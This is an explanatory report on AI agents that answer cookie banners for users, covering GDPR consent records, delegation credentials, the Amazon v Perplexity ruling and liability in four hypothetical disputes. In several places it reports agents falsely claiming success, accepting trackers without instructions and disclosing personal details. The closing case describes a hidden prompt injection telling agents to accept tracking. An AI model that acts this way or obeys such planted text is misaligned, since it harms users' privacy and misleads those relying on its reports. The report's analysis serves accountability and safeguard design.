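Local processing protects Maria only if the software doesn't also send her profile elsewhere. Agent Papaya reads banners with Gemini Nano, a model that runs inside the Chrome browser, but it also uploads what it learns about each banner to a shared database. Kripa says these uploads contain no user identifiers. Maria would have to trust this claim or rely on someone who had inspected the code.

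Freiberger also wants the agent to keep only general patterns and delete the detailed history. This conflicts with ARIEL, which reasons from individual past decisions and shows the user which one it relied on. A compromise would be to record the kind of site and the purpose, but not the name or date. The agent could then remember that Maria refused advertising at a medical supplier without storing which one, though even that entry reveals something about her health.

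## What record shows that the user made or authorised the choice?

An agent keeps a history of Maria's choices to predict her next one, but a shop needs a history as evidence that she consented. Under Article 7(1) of the European Union's GDPR, if Maria tells a regulator that she never agreed to analytics, the shop has to prove that she did.

A stored click is only part of that proof. *Conditions for Valid Consent*, guidance from Malta's data protection authority (the IDPC), calls for the company to demonstrate that consent was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. When an agent clicked for Maria, the shop needs evidence of what she knew and did, and most of that evidence is on her side of the exchange.

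### What websites store now

Many sites store the answer to a cookie banner in a format designed by the advertising industry. Under the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), run by the trade association IAB Europe, the site's consent software turns each visitor's answer into a short code, the TC String. Advertising companies read the string to find out what they may do.

The string records consent in rows of 1s and 0s. Each advertising company in the framework has a number, and a 1 in its position means yes. The purposes have their own row, according to the IAB's documentation for its TCF software. *Encode/decode consent information with the IAB GPP Framework*, the manual for a similar tool, also lists fields for the dates when the software created and last updated the string, the consent software and its version, the banner's language, and the screen on which the visitor answered. The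 screen number follows the consent software's own numbering, as *GDPR IAB TCFv2* explains, so it means little unless the software's maker has kept a copy of that screen.

None of these fields identifies who or what clicked, so the string is the same whether Maria or her agent chose the answer. A string also doesn't prove that there was a click, because code can create one without a visitor. The IAB's documentation includes a few lines of code that create a string refusing everything, and a similar program could create one that accepts.

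Until a recent revision, a 0 in the row for legitimate interests could mean either that the visitor had objected or that the banner had never listed the company. IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025) explains that strings created from 1 March 2026 must also show which companies the banner disclosed. This helps a shop prove that the information was available, but the list is the same when only an agent saw the banner.

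In March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) that a TC String is itself personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier, such as an IP address, and so identify the user. This applies even though IAB Europe couldn't make the link without outside help. The court also held that IAB Europe can be a joint controller with its members, sharing responsibility for how they handle these preferences. That responsibility doesn't automatically extend to what websites and advertisers do afterwards.

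When the case went back to Belgium, the Market Court in Brussels annulled the Belgian regulator's formal decision but confirmed its main findings and treated IAB Europe as a joint controller within the framework, according to a May 2025 update to Taylor Wessing's *IAB Transparency and Consent Framework must be improved* (2024).

A record detailed enough to show what Maria told her agent will certainly be personal data, since even a row of ones and zeros can be. The GDPR will therefore limit who may see the record and how long they may keep it.

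### What a useful record would contain

The closest thing to a standard is ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023, a specification for consent records. Two international standards bodies published it to offer guidance and get feedback before a possible full standard. In *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA*, Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024) compared it with the GDPR and built a machine-readable version. Two of them had helped write the specification.

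A record has four parts. The header identifies the record, and the next two parts describe the data use and the parties involved. The last part lists events, such as giving or withdrawing consent, and records when each happened and who expressed the choice. The company can give the user a copy, which the specification calls a consent receipt.

This structure covers most of what a shop would need to prove about its own banner, but little of what happened between Maria and her agent:

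| What the record should hold | What it helps to prove | Does ISO/IEC 27560 have a place for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text on the banner | What Maria could have read | Yes, through a link to the notice |
| The controller and other recipients | She could know who was asking | Yes |
| The purposes and types of data | The consent was specific | Yes |
| The time of the answer | Consent came before the tracking | Yes |
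| How to withdraw | She could change her mind | Yes |
| Maria's instruction to the agent | The choice was hers | No dedicated field |
| Whether the agent asked her, and what it showed her | She was informed | No dedicated field |
| The agent's reason | Her rule matched the request | No dedicated field |

A link to the notice is weak evidence by itself, because the shop may change the page. The record should also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the notice's text. If anyone later changes a word, recalculating the hash gives a different code.

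The entry for who expressed the choice is harder to adapt to agents. In Pandit and colleagues' sample record, the data subject gives consent through an "Interaction in App", and an agent using the app for her could leave the same entry. Their record format can also show that a representative, such as a parent, acted for the data subject. Listing an AI agent there would assume that software can represent someone, which the law hasn't established. Naming the user as the person who decided and the agent as the method would be more accurate. But the field is mandatory, and if the agent guessed the user's choice, there is no truthful name to enter.

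The specification allows extra fields, so agent providers could add the missing ones. One annex already covers preference signals, which might be able to record a standing instruction. But a regulator would struggle to compare records if every provider invented its own fields.

Pandit and colleagues stress that even a complete record can't by itself establish that consent was valid. The record gives a regulator or court the information to decide.

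### A record of Maria's visit

Suppose Maria visits the shop with the improved banner, which asks separately about analytics and advertising. She has a standing instruction to refuse advertising but none about analytics, so the agent asks her. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48213 |
| Data subject | Customer code 7F2K, used only at this shop |
| Controller | Example Shoes |
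| Other recipient | Example Analytics |
| Notice | Banner version 12, in English; copy saved, with its hash |
| First request | Count visits, using a cookie that lasts 30 days |
| Second request | Show personalised advertising on other sites |
| Maria's instruction | "Refuse advertising", set on 14 September 2026 |
| Was Maria asked? | Analytics: yes, full notice on her screen at 14:02:10 on 3 December 2026. Advertising: no |
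| Maria's answer | Analytics: "Allow", at 14:02:31 |
| Agent's reason | Analytics: no rule applied, so asked. Advertising: matched her rule |
| What the agent clicked | Analytics on, advertising off, at 14:02:33 |
| How to withdraw | "Cookie settings" at the foot of every page |
| Status | Analytics consent given; not withdrawn |

The shop could use this record to show that Maria had its name and purposes in front of her for 21 seconds before she agreed. It couldn't show that she read them, but it can't show that about visitors who click for themselves either.

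The times matter too. Pandit and colleagues' sample gives only dates, which wouldn't reveal whether Maria answered before the tracking started.

The shop can record the notice and the requests, but it depends on Maria's agent for a record of her instruction and answer. A language model shouldn't write that record from memory, because agents in Ramesh and colleagues' tests sometimes reported success when they had failed. The ordinary software around the model should log when the notice appeared and when Maria pressed the button. The agent's stated reason is still useful for finding mistakes, but it is the model's own account of its behaviour.

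An accurate record can also hurt the shop. If the agent had predicted Maria's answer, the entry "Was Maria asked?" would read "no", and the shop would have evidence that the consent was invalid. Some shops may therefore prefer not to receive such details. Not having them wouldn't help much if Maria complained, because the shop would still have to prove that she had consented.

### How a site could check the agent's authority

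The sample record describes one choice after it has happened. A site could also check in advance whether an agent has permission to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential that would let a site verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

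The credential builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google" and requests to let an app read a calendar. For Maria, it could work like this:

1. She signs in to an account that identifies her, such as her email account, and approves a list of permissions for the agent.
2. The account service creates a credential that names her, the agent and the permissions. It adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.
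3. The agent presents the credential to the shop.
4. The shop checks the signature with a matching public key. It then checks that the credential belongs to this agent, that it hasn't expired, and that the permissions cover the action.

A credential can also show the shop what the agent may not do. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that can't process video. The medical portal assumes it can, and the agent produces a diagnosis without the specialist's recorded assessment. If Maria's credential excluded advertising, a shop that received "Accept all" from her agent would know at once that the agent had exceeded its permission.

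But her permissions might be too subtle for a list. OAuth expresses permissions as scopes, which either allow an action or don't. "Accept analytics if the cookie lasts under a month and nobody else can read it" is harder to express this way because it depends on facts about each shop. South and colleagues suggest translating a user's ordinary language into detailed rules that software can enforce and people can audit. If the translation contained an error, the rules would still carry a valid signature, even though they misstated what she had allowed.

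Even a perfect credential proves only that the agent had authority to act. If Maria signs it on Monday and the agent finds the shop on Thursday, her signature can't show that she knew the shop's name, purposes or partners, so it doesn't show that she was informed.

The check also reduces Maria's privacy. A shop can record an ordinary cookie choice without knowing who the visitor is, but this credential links the visit to her identity. If every shop received the same identifier, they could use it to recognise her across the web, as an advertising cookie does. Giving each shop a different identifier would reduce this risk. The agent can refuse without presenting a credential, because a shop needs no proof of authority to leave her data alone.

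### Using the European digital identity wallet

The EU's planned digital identity wallet could hold such a permission as an electronic attestation. Rida's example is a spending limit, but an attestation could also record that Maria's agent may accept analytics until March. Rida notes that nobody may reject an attestation merely because it is electronic, and that some types have the same legal effect as a paper document. That makes an attestation stronger evidence of what Maria signed than a setting in a provider's app. It doesn't let her delegate consent if data protection law doesn't allow it.

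Maria's shoe shop might not accept the wallet. Only businesses that the law already requires to identify customers securely, such as banks and telephone companies, will have to accept it, and Rida expects even this to happen gradually.

The wallet may be more useful for storing evidence. Pandit and colleagues suggest keeping consent receipts in it, with a dashboard where the user can see all her consents and withdraw them. They also describe letting the user offer consent instead of answering a banner. Maria would offer the shop a specific consent from her wallet, keep the record herself, and send the shop a signed receipt. The shop would then have evidence of a choice whose limits she had set. But if the agent could operate the wallet alone, the signature would show only that someone or something had used it.

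### Did the agent follow the terms?

In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes recording how an agent behaves after it accepts a service's terms. He once built a system that stored which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted, but the median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. He calls this kind of record proof of acceptance, and contrasts it with proof of adherence, which would show that an agent checked the relevant clause before each action.

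Under his proposal, the service publishes its terms as a list of machine-readable clauses, each with a permanent identifier. The agent then creates a consent record, which must mark every clause as understood or disputed. Before each action, the agent adds an "adherence event" that records the clause it considered, its decision to proceed, refuse or escalate, and its reason. If the agent disputes a clause, the service blocks only the functions that clause governs. When the terms change, the agent can see which clauses are new.

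Suppose the shop's terms forbid agents to copy customer reviews. If Maria asks for a summary of the reviews, her agent could record that it read this clause and decided to link to them instead. The shop could later inspect that record.

In Kadaboina's proposal, "consent" means that the agent accepts the service's terms. The resulting record can help show that Maria's agent followed the shop's rules, but not that the shop respected her choice about her data. To protect her, the shop would have to record which consent covered each use of her data.

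Kadaboina used a formal model to verify the order of the steps, including that no service call happens without an earlier consent record. The model can't verify that the agent understood a clause or gave its real reason. For these, the proposal relies on the agent's own statements, which he lists as a limitation. Digital signatures show who signed a statement and whether anyone has changed it, but not whether it was true.

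### Passing a withdrawal down the chain

A record also has to help Maria change her mind, which becomes harder when agents pass work to other agents. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to book a trip. The assistant gives the job to a software travel agent, which contacts a hotel's agent and a booking system. All three receive the user's name and dates, but the user may know only about the assistant.

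A browser can send a privacy signal directly to every site, but in a chain of agents, each agent has to pass the user's preference on to the next. The two main protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Kochar and colleagues found that 16 of the 22 technology companies they examined use MCP in their own products and five use A2A. Neither protocol has a field for the preference, and Kadaboina points out that neither defines a consent record.

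Both protocols do have room for additions. Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes that carry a preference in a general-purpose "meta" field. In one, an assistant planned a trip to Japan with help from two other agents. Each agent that received the user's data also received the preference, and the system stopped saving the trip to the user's profile but still produced the same itinerary.

In another, less successful prototype, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' sites. The publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging its visits, but the agent provider's log of which publishers the agent had contacted and what it had asked them hardly changed.

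The prototypes show that a preference can be sent along with new data. A withdrawal also has to apply to data that companies already hold, which Kochar and colleagues leave outside their system. For that, each company would have to label the data with the ID number of the consent that covers it and keep a list of everyone it sent the data to. When Maria withdrew her consent, her agent would send that number to the shop. The shop would stop using the data and forward the withdrawal to its analytics company, which would do the same for its own recipients. Each company would then send a confirmation to whoever had sent it the withdrawal.

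The ISO record already has fields for recipients and withdrawals, so it could support the first steps. Article 19 of the GDPR also requires a controller that erases data to tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But if one company fails to forward the message, the companies after it in the chain don't receive it. Kancherla and colleagues found such failures even on ordinary websites, where the chains are probably simpler.

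A confirmation doesn't prove deletion either. Maria can inspect her own laptop, as Kochar and colleagues note, but she has to trust a company that stores her data on its servers.

### How much should anyone keep?

Like a preference profile, a full log of the agent's work could protect Maria but also expose her. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because the logs that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows companies to collect only the personal data they need.

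Kochar and colleagues would keep an agent's record of its actions only as long as the task requires, unless the law requires longer. Article 7(1) requires a shop that relies on consent to keep evidence for longer, since it may have to prove Maria's choice long after her shoes have arrived. But that doesn't mean the shop needs the agent's whole history, or that the agent provider needs a copy of everything.

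Jenkins and colleagues suggest dividing logs into layers with different access rules and retention periods, and disclosing only what a dispute requires. For Maria, the full record could stay on her own device. The shop would receive a signed receipt with the notice, her answer, the times and confirmation that she was asked. The shop wouldn't learn her rule about advertising or anything about other shops, and the provider might not need to keep a copy.

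The shop should get its receipt at the time of the choice. If the only evidence were on Maria's device, she could delete it, perhaps innocently, and the shop could no longer prove that she had consented.

Companies also need to decide what to include in the receipt. The ISO specification advises against putting sensitive information directly into consent records and suggests masking it or replacing it with codes. Pandit and colleagues' sample record nevertheless shows an email address and an official identity number in full, but their sample receipt omits both. A receipt from Maria's medical supplier would need particular care.

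Deleting chats quickly protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence. Kochar and colleagues report that Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. If Maria gave her instruction in one of those chats and the shop hadn't obtained a receipt, the best evidence of her choice could be gone before anyone questioned that choice.

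## Who is responsible for a wrong click, and what might regulators and courts decide?

Suppose Maria finds, a month after buying the shoes, that the shop's advertising partners have been tracking her since the day her agent visited. She could complain about the shop, which relied on the click, or about the agent provider, whose software made it. Either company might reply that she sent the agent herself.

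Courts have offered little guidance on who is responsible for a wrong click. In August 2026, a US appeals court found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do, as McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. That case was about access to a website, not consent. Spain's regulator has written about the risk of agents consenting for people, but it was not ruling on a specific case.

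### What regulators have said

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warned in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026) that an agent "could be giving consents or entering into contracts on behalf of a user". This might happen by mistake, because of an attack, or in exchange for access to a service such as news. The last case covers an agent that accepts cookies to read an article.

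The other passage is about outside services that an organisation's agent uses. Suppose an employer's agent books a rental car, and the rental site asks the employee to consent to something unrelated to the booking. The AEPD accepts that this can be lawful if the employee isn't mistaken about whom she is dealing with, and if the agent can't give consent automatically "without some kind of control".

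That passage doesn't specify what control is required. Elsewhere, the AEPD describes four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only makes proposals to one that acts while a person observes. It also suggests requiring an express action by the user before some data is transferred to third parties. A rule Maria set months earlier might count as some kind of control, but she wouldn't know which shop was asking. An agent could therefore meet the AEPD's condition and still fail to give valid consent under the GDPR.

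The AEPD wrote this guidance for organisations that use agents in their own work. It left out domestic use, though it noted that this may raise legal questions too. Its advice on managing consent includes lists of what each person allows and forbids, but these lists are for people whose data an organisation's agents handle. A provider could use similar lists for Maria's settings, but the AEPD wasn't describing an agent that uses them to answer cookie banners.

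The UK's ICO has paid more attention to consumers' own agents. In *AI'll get that* (ICO, 2026), a January statement, its executive director William Malcolm expected personal agents to pay for goods and book flights. He said the ICO would work with developers and deployers during 2026 so that they know what the law requires. The accompanying report offers organisations the ICO's "early thoughts", and Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* points out that it isn't formal guidance.

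In its report, the ICO writes that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *ICO Tech Futures report agentic AI*, 2026), so a company can't avoid responsibility by saying that the machine decided.

The ICO expects it to be difficult to determine which company is responsible when several firms supply different parts of an agent, according to techUK's *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI opportunities and considerations*. SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI* adds that the ICO thinks the way a system is built affects how data protection law applies to it.

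For a cookie banner, the ICO's ordinary guidance on third-party consent is more useful than this report. At EU level, Talus set out conditions for consent through software settings in her 2023 letter for the EDPB. She wasn't discussing AI agents, but her conditions don't exempt a setting in an agent.

### Amazon v Perplexity

The appeals court's remark about missing case law comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops on Amazon for users. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, but it never took effect. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August.

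Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law. The judges therefore had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out their reasoning. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly.

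The judges concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help, because the Act applies to people and the assistant is a tool, however advanced. They were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

The judges kept the ruling narrow and didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider's servers communicate directly with the site. Agents that run a browser on the provider's servers are an example of the second kind.

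Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August (FindLaw, 2026), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law, which the judges had left open. In an amended complaint filed on 21 September, it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and told Muse's users in a pop-up that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to.

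In this dispute, Amazon wants its customers to need its permission before they send an agent. A cookie banner works in the other direction, because the shop needs Maria's permission to track her. If Perplexity eventually wins, more people will be able to send agents into their accounts, but that won't settle what the agents may agree to there.

A shop could still cite the ruling in a consent case to argue that the agent was Maria's tool, so the click was hers. But European courts don't have to follow a US ruling, and access is much easier to attribute to someone than consent. Maria can access a site without knowing what is on it, but to give informed consent she has to know what she is agreeing to.

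The argument would be especially awkward for a site that bans agents, because the site would be relying on a banned agent's click as the customer's consent.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat the access dispute as an economic problem. Users spend time setting up an agent, and its provider spends money adapting it to a platform. If the platform can then block the agent, it can demand a share of the benefit. Users and providers who expect this invest less. Giving users an unconditional right to send agents removes the threat, but the provider then has too little reason to spend money on safety, because some of the harm falls on other people.

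One proposal is to certify agents. A platform would have to admit any agent that meets standards such as explicit authorisation, audit records and data minimisation, but could refuse agents that don't. The simulations used to test the idea are meant as illustrations, not estimates of a real dispute.

Such a right would bind the platform but would not change what counts as consent. A shop would have to let a certified agent click the buttons on its site, but clicking "Accept all" would still count as consent only if it reflected an informed choice by Maria. Certification could help if its standards required agents to refuse trackers unless the user had decided to allow them.

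### When the website is responsible

The shop carries most of the risk under the GDPR, because it chose to use the trackers and has to prove that Maria consented. If it can't, a regulator can order it to stop using the data and delete it, even if the shop acted in good faith.

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may fine a controller only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A shop that had a fair banner and no sign that software was answering could argue that its breach was neither intentional nor negligent. So an honest shop may lose the data after an agent's wrong click but avoid a fine.

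The advertising partners are responsible too. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its pages, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The same court held that the shop and Facebook were joint controllers for collecting and sending the data, but that the shop wasn't responsible for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, Maria could complain about the shoe shop for letting the trackers collect her data, and about each partner for how it later used the data.

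The shop has a much weaker defence if it knows that its visitor is an agent. It might learn this from the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends to identify itself. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself either, but Amazon's pop-up suggests that a large site can often recognise an agent anyway.

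Even if the shop knows that an agent clicked, it can't tell who chose the answer, because a click that relays the user's decision looks the same as one the agent made without instructions. But the shop does have a reason to doubt an acceptance, so it could ask the agent for a receipt showing that it consulted Maria, or email her a link to confirm. Until it gets a reply, it should leave the advertising trackers off.

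Some shops may prefer not to know whether a visitor is an agent, but a regulator could call it negligent to ignore obvious signs of automation. Shops also shouldn't examine every visitor's device to look for agents. The EDPB treats fingerprinting as access to the user's device, so the search could itself require consent. Agents that openly identified themselves would largely solve this problem, but they would also be easier to block.

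### When the agent provider is responsible

The provider may be a controller or a processor (a company that handles data on a controller's behalf), depending on what it does with Maria's data. The AEPD says a company supplying an agent to an organisation is normally that organisation's processor. If the agent runs entirely on the organisation's own equipment, no other company's role needs analysing.

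This doesn't translate neatly to Maria, who isn't an organisation. One could treat her as the person giving the instructions and the provider as her processor. But she doesn't decide how many screenshots the agent takes, how long the provider keeps them or whether it trains models on them. For decisions like these, the provider is better described as a controller. No single label will fit everything it does:

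| What the provider does | Its probable role |
|---|---|
| Supplies software that runs on Maria's device and sends nothing back | None |
| Receives screenshots only to work out the next click | Processor or controller, open to dispute |
| Keeps her conversations to train its models | Controller |
| Builds a privacy profile for its own purposes | Controller |
| Receives data through a tracker on the shop's site | Controller of that data |

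A controller needs its own legal basis for using the data and must inform Maria about that use. A processor must follow the controller's instructions, and it becomes a controller if it starts deciding why and how the data is used.

None of these roles automatically makes the provider responsible for the shop's trackers. Maria's lawyer might argue that *Fashion ID* extends to the provider, since the agent's click also made the tracking possible, but the comparison is weak for most providers. The clothing shop in that case chose to put Facebook's button on its pages and benefited from the publicity, whereas a provider doesn't choose the shop's partners and usually gains nothing from them.

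In tests by Ukani and colleagues, two agents gave away personal details for a discount. A cookie click lets other companies collect data, but these agents themselves disclosed facts they already held. If those facts came from the provider's own servers, and the user never asked the agent to share them, the provider would find it much harder to avoid responsibility than for a cookie click.

Maria also has a contract with the provider. EU rules on digital content and services require software sold to consumers to match its description and work as consumers can reasonably expect. If the provider advertised that the agent protects its users' privacy, an agent that accepts every tracker doesn't match that description. Maria could demand a repair and, if that failed, a partial refund or an end to the contract, but none of these remedies would recover the data.

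The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, won't help much here either. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a loss of privacy by itself.

Providers may try to avoid these claims with terms that make the user responsible for everything the agent does. The AEPD counts shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision as one of the threats that agents create. Blaming Maria for a click would be particularly hard if the provider's software never gave her a chance to prevent it.

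Legislators could make the provider's duties clearer. In an April 2026 working paper, Hacker and Holweg propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent, and a "traffic light" system in which an agent's authorisation depends on the task's risk. In the US, Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

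### When the provider profits from a yes

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and many shops use its trackers. If Maria sends Muse, Meta's agent, to a shop whose banner lists Meta as a partner, and Muse accepts, Meta has in effect answered its own request for her data. In *Orange România*, the Court of Justice gave no weight to a box that the phone company's own staff had ticked, and a click by Muse would be open to the same objection. Google would have the same problem with Project Mariner.

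A provider in this position couldn't easily claim ignorance, because it would know that its own software had answered and could check whether the user had decided. The comparison with *Fashion ID* is also much stronger when the provider gains from the tracking.

None of this shows that any provider has trained its agent to accept. Researchers could test for such training by giving an agent the same banner many times and changing only the names of the advertising partners. If the agent accepted more often when its own provider was on the list, that would be strong evidence of bias.

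A provider that doesn't sell advertising may still have a reason to get its agent past banners quickly, because it earns a commission on each purchase or wants the agent to finish more tasks than a competitor's. Germany's recognition scheme for consent services excludes services with a financial interest in the user's answer, so a provider that earned commissions might struggle to qualify.

### What the user risks

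The GDPR doesn't apply to people who use personal data for purely personal or household activities. Maria therefore doesn't take on a company's duties when she sends an agent to buy her own shoes, and a regulator can't fine her under the GDPR because the agent clicked the wrong button. The exemption doesn't protect the agent's provider, because under Recital 18 the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for such activities.

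The exemption also has limits. In *Ryneš* (2014), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice held that it didn't cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. It wouldn't cover Maria either if she used the agent to contact customers of her business.

Her agent may also get requests for other people's data. Suppose an app offers a discount if she shares her address book, and the agent accepts. Even if she had told it to accept, her agreement couldn't count as her friends' consent, because the data is about them. The exemption may protect her from liability, but the app's maker would still need a legal basis for using her friends' details.

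Breach of contract is a more realistic risk for Maria. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms for users. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users if Perplexity isn't liable. He worries that people could break a site's terms without realising it. Even if Maria broke the shop's terms, that wouldn't amount to consent to tracking. The shop might be entitled to close her account, but it couldn't use the breach to justify keeping her data.

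### Four disputes and their likely outcomes

In each of these cases, Maria lives in the EU and complains to her data protection authority. The outcomes are predictions based on the rules and judgments described so far.

#### The agent accepts everything without instructions

Maria asked her agent only for shoes, and it clicked "Accept all" because the consent banner was blocking the page. The shop argues that the click came from her browser, that it couldn't have known about the agent, and that people are responsible for the tools they use. Maria replies that she never saw the request and never wanted the trackers.

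Maria would probably win, and the shop would have to delete the data. With its best argument, the shop might get the click treated as hers, but the click still wouldn't count as consent. A fine is unlikely if the banner was fair and the shop had no reason to suspect that an agent was clicking.

Her original banner, with its hundreds of partners, would probably fail anyway, so an authority might decide her complaint without mentioning the agent. Many early complaints will probably end this way, since so many banners have faults. A ruling about agents would require a case in which the shop's banner had no such faults.

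Compensation is less certain. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim for harm that isn't financial, but the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach without damage isn't enough. Maria could argue that losing control of her data counts as damage. A court might accept this, but would probably award little for a month of shoe advertising.

#### The site ignores a standing refusal

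Suppose Maria's agent follows her rule to refuse advertising and clicks "Reject all", but the shop's advertising trackers load anyway. The shop has no consent for them, even if the agent's refusal was invalid. The shop chose its banner software and is responsible for what its site does, even if it blames the company that supplied the software.

This case is the easiest of the four to predict. The shop loses, and it is more likely to be fined than in the first case because the fault was within its control and it could have found it by testing the button. California's case against Polaris, whose "Decline All" button didn't stop a Meta tracker, shows that regulators will pursue this kind of failure.

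Maria would have difficulty proving what happened. Her agent's statement that it refused consent is weak evidence because agents have often wrongly reported success. A log of the trackers that loaded after the click would be much stronger evidence. An authority could also visit the site and repeat the test without an agent.

Her complaint wouldn't reach data uses that never depended on consent, such as fraud screening.

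#### The agent relays Maria's decision

The agent shows Maria the improved banner, which names the shop and one analytics company. She chooses to allow analytics, and the agent clicks for her. She later complains that only she can consent and that software pressed the button.

An authority would probably uphold the consent because the user saw the request and answered it, and the agent only delivered her answer. This also fits the AEPD's demand for some kind of control. The shop could still lose if nobody had kept a receipt for the consent.

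If the agent had shown Maria a summary that left out the analytics company, the authority would probably find the consent invalid, but it could hardly justify fining a shop that had done everything right. The shop might want to recover its costs from Maria's provider, but they normally have no contract, so it would have to rely on national tort law.

If the agent pressed the wrong switch and also allowed advertising, the analytics consent would probably still be valid, because the shop had asked about the two separately. The advertising consent would be invalid, because Maria had never agreed to it.

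#### A deceptive banner misleads the agent

Maria told her agent to refuse advertising, but the agent accepts it on an online marketplace that hides the reject button behind several screens and labels advertising "improving your experience".

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it applies only to platforms that publish content or offers for their users, such as marketplaces and social networks, and most small platforms are exempt. The shoe shop isn't covered because it sells its own stock.

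Article 25 of the Digital Services Act usually doesn't apply to a deceptive cookie banner, even on a large marketplace, because its ban excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or by the EU's law on unfair commercial practices. Consent to the use of personal data falls under the GDPR, so the authority would probably decide the case under that law and find the consent invalid, both because the banner was misleading and because Maria had chosen the opposite. A separate penalty under the Digital Services Act is unlikely.

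Blaming the agent for being easy to fool shouldn't help the marketplace, since the same banner would mislead many people. Maria might still have a contract claim against the provider if the agent missed a reject button that a reasonably careful user would have found.

The case would be harder if the marketplace showed people a fair banner but hid text in the page's code instructing any AI agent to accept. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The marketplace could truthfully say that it deceived no human visitor.

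Article 25 protects the people who use a platform, and Maria uses it through her agent, so her lawyer could argue that deceiving the agent impairs her ability to decide. The marketplace would answer that she made no decision on its site. An authority probably wouldn't have to settle this, because the GDPR requires companies to use personal data fairly, and planting a secret instruction to obtain someone's data is plainly unfair. The instruction would also show that the marketplace expected agents to visit, so it couldn't claim it thought Maria clicked the button herself. Of the four cases, this one seems most likely to lead to a large fine.
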